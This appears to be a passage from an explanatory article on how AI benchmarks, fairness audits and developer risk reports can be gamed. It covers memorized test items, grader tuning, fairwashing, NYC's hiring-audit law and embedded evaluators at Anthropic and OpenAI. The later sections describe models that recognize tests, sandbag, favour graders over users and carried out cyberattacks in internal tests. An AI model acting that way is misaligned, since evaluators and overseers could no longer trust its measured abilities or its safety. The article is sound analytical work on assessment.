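| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. In one case, it wrote out the next four HumanEval problems in order, including a typo from the original.

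The last column underestimates ability, because a model may also be able to solve the questions it has memorized. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to under 4, which can't be its real level. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

Older models show a smaller effect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, against six models including GPT-4o. It estimated a contamination rate of 13.8% and a gain of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

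Agents that carry out longer tasks can also learn a test's hidden rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, that requires a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to list the task's instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden test. A model that knows choral music might have guessed those ranges, but K3.1 Pro produced apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the rule, which is hard to explain as guesswork.

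*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored very high both in Moonshot's own tests and in those of the outside firm Artificial Analysis. An outside run of the same public test can stop a developer from choosing its best run, but a model that has memorized the answers will still get them right.

### Graders' tastes and flattering settings

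A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using the test itself. Arena's questions change constantly, but 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month, and developers that supply models directly to Arena can collect every question their models receive. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena questions. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the extra training apparently taught the model to do well on Arena-style questions and little else. Arena objected that a language model, not people, had judged the answers. The experiment therefore shows that tuning a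 model to a grader works, but not how many points the model would gain with human voters.

Some models seem to have learned to look for a grader. The biotechnology company LatchBio read some of the 2,544 records of Kimi K3 working on the company's biology tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model often referred to a "grader" when there wasn't one, and did worse on the tests than its coding scores had suggested. Biology and coding are different skills, so the weaker results alone don't prove that its developer, Moonshot, had tuned the model to benchmarks.

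Settings matter most for agents, because their scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, time limits and retries. On the web development tasks in *JoyFrontBench* (2026), Kimi K3 built a working application 56.7% of the time with one harness and 45.7% with another. GLM-5.3 did better with the second harness, which moved it from fifth place to second. A developer that tries both can report whichever result is better for its model.

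*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four developers published with new models in early September 2026. Google and Meta ran their own models but took many competitors' results from leaderboards or from the competitors' announcements. On one benchmark, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Self-interest can't explain that gap, because Meta reported the higher score for its competitor's model. The two companies probably used different settings or versions of the test. Still, readers will be misled if they treat such a table as a controlled experiment.

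### How much of the rise is real

Scores also rise because models get better. Testing models on new tasks helps distinguish this improvement from memorization, because only real ability should carry over.

In May 2026, when the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE was new, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved 24% of its tasks, according to VentureBeat. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks, but only 68.0% after researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. At face value, Moonshot's score rose by about 60 points in six months, and about 44 of those points remained after the changes, which would make roughly three-quarters of the rise real progress. This estimate is crude because the two tests used different setups and the changes may have made the tasks harder for any model. Familiarity with the original tasks may also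 help a model solve the modified ones, which would make the real share smaller.

Other evidence points to substantial progress. Two of the four base models above lost less than two points when the leaked questions were counted as wrong. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) found that agents could adapt to obscure languages, for which they are unlikely to have memorized many solutions. But the six agents' scores differed much more in these languages than on mainstream coding tests, where some were close to the maximum score.

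Rankings are less reliable than the general rise in scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on new tasks written by experts. Four of them had scored within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, but they were 34.8 points apart on the new tasks. The top two models were the same on both tests, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from third to sixth. The scoring and the harness also differed, so contamination may not be the cause. Even so, a lead of one or two points on a public benchmark gives a buyer little reason to prefer one model over another.

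### Private questions, new questions and outside testers

Many evaluators now keep some questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions that it doesn't use for scoring. Testing a model on the developer's own servers reveals the private questions to the developer, so the evaluator also needs a promise that the developer won't keep them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) instead proposes releasing questions in a form that models can be tested on but can't learn from. Another drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an audit of the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified that found material defects in 59.4% of the problems it inspected.

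Replacing old questions limits how long leaked questions are useful, but it makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Arena has this problem because its mix of questions shifts over time. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of its 243 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, removing one of four models just before the questions changed also changed the ranking of the other three. An evaluator that changes its questions therefore has to keep retesting some older models.

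Evaluators can also look for contamination by comparing models whose training data ended at different times. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) kept its questions off the public web until publication and used this comparison to check for leaks. If scores jump only for models trained after a test became public, and those models show no such jump on unpublished questions, contamination is the more likely explanation.

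Independent testers can at least hold the settings constant. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs models itself on 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Agents with internet access sometimes look up the solutions during the test, and catching this requires a different check. Terminal-Bench announced that an AI judge would examine every successful attempt for such shortcuts and that developers could challenge its findings. It also said it would publish the judge's code so that developers could check their submissions in advance. Publishing the code helps honest developers avoid false accusations, but it also lets dishonest ones adjust their cheating until the judge no longer detects it.

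## Audits and risk reports on AI systems

Audits and risk reports on AI systems assess whether the systems are lawful or safe. The developer usually controls what the assessor can see and which questions it may investigate, and sometimes what it may publish. The developer can also change the system after the assessor has finished.

### What an auditor can learn from a model's answers

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's lending model approves men and women at the same rate. The regulator's auditor has *query access*, meaning it can send applications to the model and see its answers, but not its code, training data or parameters (the numbers it learned in training). If the bank is honest, query access is enough. With about 770 random applications from each group, the auditor can usually measure the gap in approval rates to within 5 percentage points, however many customers the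 bank has.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied a company that may swap its model after the audit:

1. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as decision trees.
2. The auditor sends its queries, and the model answers them.
3. The company may then switch to a different model of the same type. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited queries, because the auditor could send those again.

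Suppose the audit covers a share $q$ of each group and finds equal approval rates. If the bank's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, then

$$\text{largest gap the bank could introduce later} = 1-q$$

If a bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, an auditor might check 100 of each and see 50 approvals in both groups. The bank could then approve the other 900 men and reject the other 900 women without changing any of the 200 audited decisions. It would approve 95% of men and 5% of women. With a million applicants in each group, the auditor would have to check more than 950,000 per group to guarantee a gap in approval rates below 5 percentage points.

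Godinot and colleagues proved that no choice of questions beats random sampling when a model is so flexible that its answer to one question reveals nothing about its answer to the next. An auditor can learn more from each answer when the model is simpler. For example, if the auditor knows that a bank approves everyone above a certain income, a few well-chosen applications will locate the threshold. In tests on common types of model, the more flexible ones, which companies often use, were harder to audit.

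This is a worst case. Lending records would soon expose a bank that rejected nearly every woman. The bank also has to know which applications came from the auditor, so the auditor can protect itself by hiding test applications among real ones or by sampling real decisions later.

A company might also change its model's answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) has the auditor check the answers against a *prior*, the set of models it could reasonably expect for the task. Suppose the auditor expects an honest bank's model to correctly predict repayment for 85% to 90% of past borrowers, and this bank's model gets 88% right. If the bank reverses 10% of the answers to hide a gap between groups, and those answers were as accurate as the rest, accuracy falls to about 80% and the auditor becomes suspicious. But the bank can reverse nearly 4% and stay above 85%, enough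 to hide a gap of about 8 points between two groups of equal size. The auditor also has to keep the repayment records secret, because a bank that had them could reverse only the wrong answers, which would make its model look more accurate.

### Explanations and discarded models

Asking a company to explain its decisions doesn't prevent gaming, because the explanation can be misleading. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a company can justify an unfair model with a simpler set of rules that looks fairer and usually gives the same answers. It introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for such rules.

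Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and explains its decisions with a set of simple rules. If the rules match 95% of the 200 decisions, they differ on ten. If those ten are all women whom the bank rejected and the rules would approve, the explanation shows an approval gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. At 90% agreement, the explanation could show no gap, provided that simple enough rules exist.

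In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations that make an unfair model look fair can also fit decisions about people outside the group that asked for an explanation. A company could therefore reuse the same explanation for later unfair decisions. The researchers expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice, and suggest measuring how much fairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. If it varies a lot, the explanation a company chose to present is weak evidence that the model is fair.

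A developer can also train many models and keep the one that looks best, as with leaderboards. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this *soft manipulation*, and uses *hard manipulation* for directly editing a trained model's parameters. It assumes that developers will describe their methods vaguely but avoid outright lies, which could bring severe penalties. Under that assumption, what the auditor catches depends on what it gets:

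| What the auditor gets | Edited parameters | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| Data and code, plus a plan registered in advance | Caught | Possibly caught |

Even retraining the model from the same code and data doesn't reveal cherry-picking, because it reproduces only the model that the developer kept.

An auditor who can only query a model can't establish that the company will keep using that model, that customers get the same answers, or how many other models the company tried first. The auditor can prove a violation by finding one, but can't prove compliance, because good answers to some questions don't guarantee good answers to the rest.

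Auditors have run into some of these problems in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, data promised to researchers arrived after long delays, never arrived, or contained errors that undermined their published work. These incidents show how much auditors depend on the companies they audit, but not that the companies were trying to influence the results.

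### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of any automated hiring tool that the law covers and to publish the results. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

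In practice, the employer decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer can say its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders can hardly check whether this is true.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the audits of 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 employers may have broken the law, decided that it didn't cover them, or used no such tool, so the count can't measure compliance. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Some employers with worse results may have dropped the tool, which would be a success for the law, while others may have concluded that they didn't have to publish.

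The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Employers that do publish an audit have some choice over its data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules allow an audit to leave out certain periods as long as it discloses this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every quarter, and the tool always selects 40 of the men. It selects 35 women in each of the first three quarters and 15 in the fourth. The impact ratio for the whole year is 0.75, but without the fourth quarter it is 0.875. The rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating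 bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company builds software for these audits, list data reliability among the law's practical problems.

### European rules, certificates and insurance

European law requires some outside assessment, but often lets companies assess themselves. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Under the AI Act, suppliers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, may assess their own compliance. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for serious risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, they also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The European Commission can also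 evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

Certifiers also assess AI companies, but they mostly assess procedures. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organization assesses risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under this standard. The certificate is evidence that a company has a process for assessing its models, but an auditor can issue it without testing whether any of them is safe.

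A few insurers examine the product itself. Armilla, which launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and pays if its performance later deteriorates. Armilla has good reason to make the first test hard to game, because an inflated starting score would make a later claim more likely. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers a standard for AI agents, audits against it, and insurance. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it may have to pay for the resulting losses if its audits are too lenient. The incentive to test strictly is weaker for a catastrophe, since the policy limit caps the insurer's loss.

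### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some developers of the most capable models also publish risk reports, in which they assess themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page report that Anthropic published in August, part of which concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also argues that undetected misalignment that is severe and affects everything a model does is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the remaining harm. From this, it concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low.

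METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

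Doubts about an assessment's methods matter even if its conclusion is right. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the assessment would conclude "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. After reading a conclusion of "low", the reader should still think there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is high. If the assessment missed only 10% of high risks, that chance would fall to about 1.2%.

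METR's main reason for agreeing, the model's limited ability, will also weaken as models become more capable, so the next report will need better evidence about alignment or safeguards to reach the same conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the conclusions didn't change before publication.

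METR (2026) had made a similar judgment in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the report's evidence didn't support this claim, partly because it relied on a small survey about how staff used the model. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

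METR published two versions of that review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. This practice is useful because readers can't tell how good the original report was if an assessor publishes only its verdict on the corrected one.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds for judging its own models, and it had changed the one for automated AI research since its previous report. The new threshold is AI progress at roughly twice its pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic said it hadn't reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

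### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it could query the model and had a little extra information. It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the model did too well for the tasks to show the limit of its abilities.

Apollo Research tests AI models for *scheming*, meaning covert behaviour against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of finished models aren't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Finally, models may recognize that they are being tested.

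In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work within the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

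| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Question | How risky the company's models and practices are | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
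| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

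Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models could be the most important restriction, because Apollo's first reason is about those models. A model can do serious harm inside a company even if the company never sells it. Anthropic's August report, for example, covers an unreleased model that the company's staff use heavily. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them, but the public won't.

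OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo must either confirm the information independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore keep a fact that Apollo can't confirm out of the report by declining to sign, although Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined. Elsewhere, assessors ask for attestations so that they can hold the assessed party to them. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or speak carelessly, but it makes their testimony less useful, and the MORSECORP case shows how much an insider's account can matter.

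Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them. METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). That run is a sensible place to look, and METR can set its own priorities within it, but OpenAI chose it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

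The evaluators' best protection may be their right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". A company can still refuse access, but the evaluators can report the refusal. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR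 says could be read in more than one way.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

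Evaluators also disagree about what they should do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, as auditors do in other industries. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to verify and leave out important questions. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate those questions themselves and publish as much evidence as possible. Otherwise a company could choose an overly friendly evaluator and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The two approaches can be combined, but they have different weaknesses. The developer decides which claims there are to check, and it may redact evidence that an open investigation depends on.

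### Systems that respond to being tested

The biggest difference from other fields is that an AI system may behave differently because somebody is testing it. A company's backups work or fail the same way whether or not an auditor is watching. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during tests only because somebody had programmed them to, but an AI model can acquire this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

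Suppose a model does something harmful in one out of 100 real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real work, 1,000 tests should reveal about ten harmful acts. If it recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the evaluator should expect to see only one, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Running ten times as many tests would make up for this. But if the model recognizes every test, running more won't help, and the evaluator needs more realistic tests or records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

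A model could also do worse work than it is capable of without saying so, which Anthropic's report calls *sandbagging*. Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if its model completes more than 50 of 100 difficult tasks. If the model could complete 60 but holds back and completes 40, the developer will wrongly conclude that the stronger safeguards are unnecessary. Repeating the test won't help if the model holds back every time.

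This possibility weakens any argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, which was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic in October. Such an argument depends on the model performing as well as it can in tests. Anthropic's report therefore makes a separate claim about hidden abilities, and it lists as another limitation that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

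Theories of gaming usually assume that the assessed party knows its own risk and decides whether to hide it. An AI developer may be honest and still be wrong, because the AI system's behavior has misled the developer as well as the assessor. A fine for false reports would give the developer a reason to test more carefully, but it wouldn't directly change what the system does.

The developer can respond by training the model until it passes, but then the developer, like the assessor, must work out whether the model has improved or has learned what the test rewards. Cotra writes that this is hard to tell when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. More training against a test could therefore make a high score less informative.

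### Documented gaming and mere opportunity

AI developers have many opportunities to game safety assessments, but there is much less evidence that they do it. Meta's promotion of Llama 4 with a different version's score is well documented, but that score measured chat quality rather than safety. Anthropic counted the missing survey answer as a "no", which made its safety case look slightly stronger. One miscounted answer in a small survey could easily be an honest error, and METR didn't accuse Anthropic of anything worse. The redactions in November are also documented, but a company might have made the same ones purely to protect its secrets from competitors.

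Developers have also published findings that make them look worse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons hadn't covered some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also let METR publish its critical October review without redactions, although the company could have vetoed publication.

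These disclosures are some evidence that risk reports are more than marketing. They are weaker evidence that the reports are complete, since outsiders can't count the problems a company found and left out. A company may also gain credibility by admitting to a problem it has already fixed.

Developers that don't take part in an assessment are even harder to evaluate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could run without the companies' involvement because anyone can download the models. Such tests can't show how a developer uses or monitors its models internally, or what it has built but not released.
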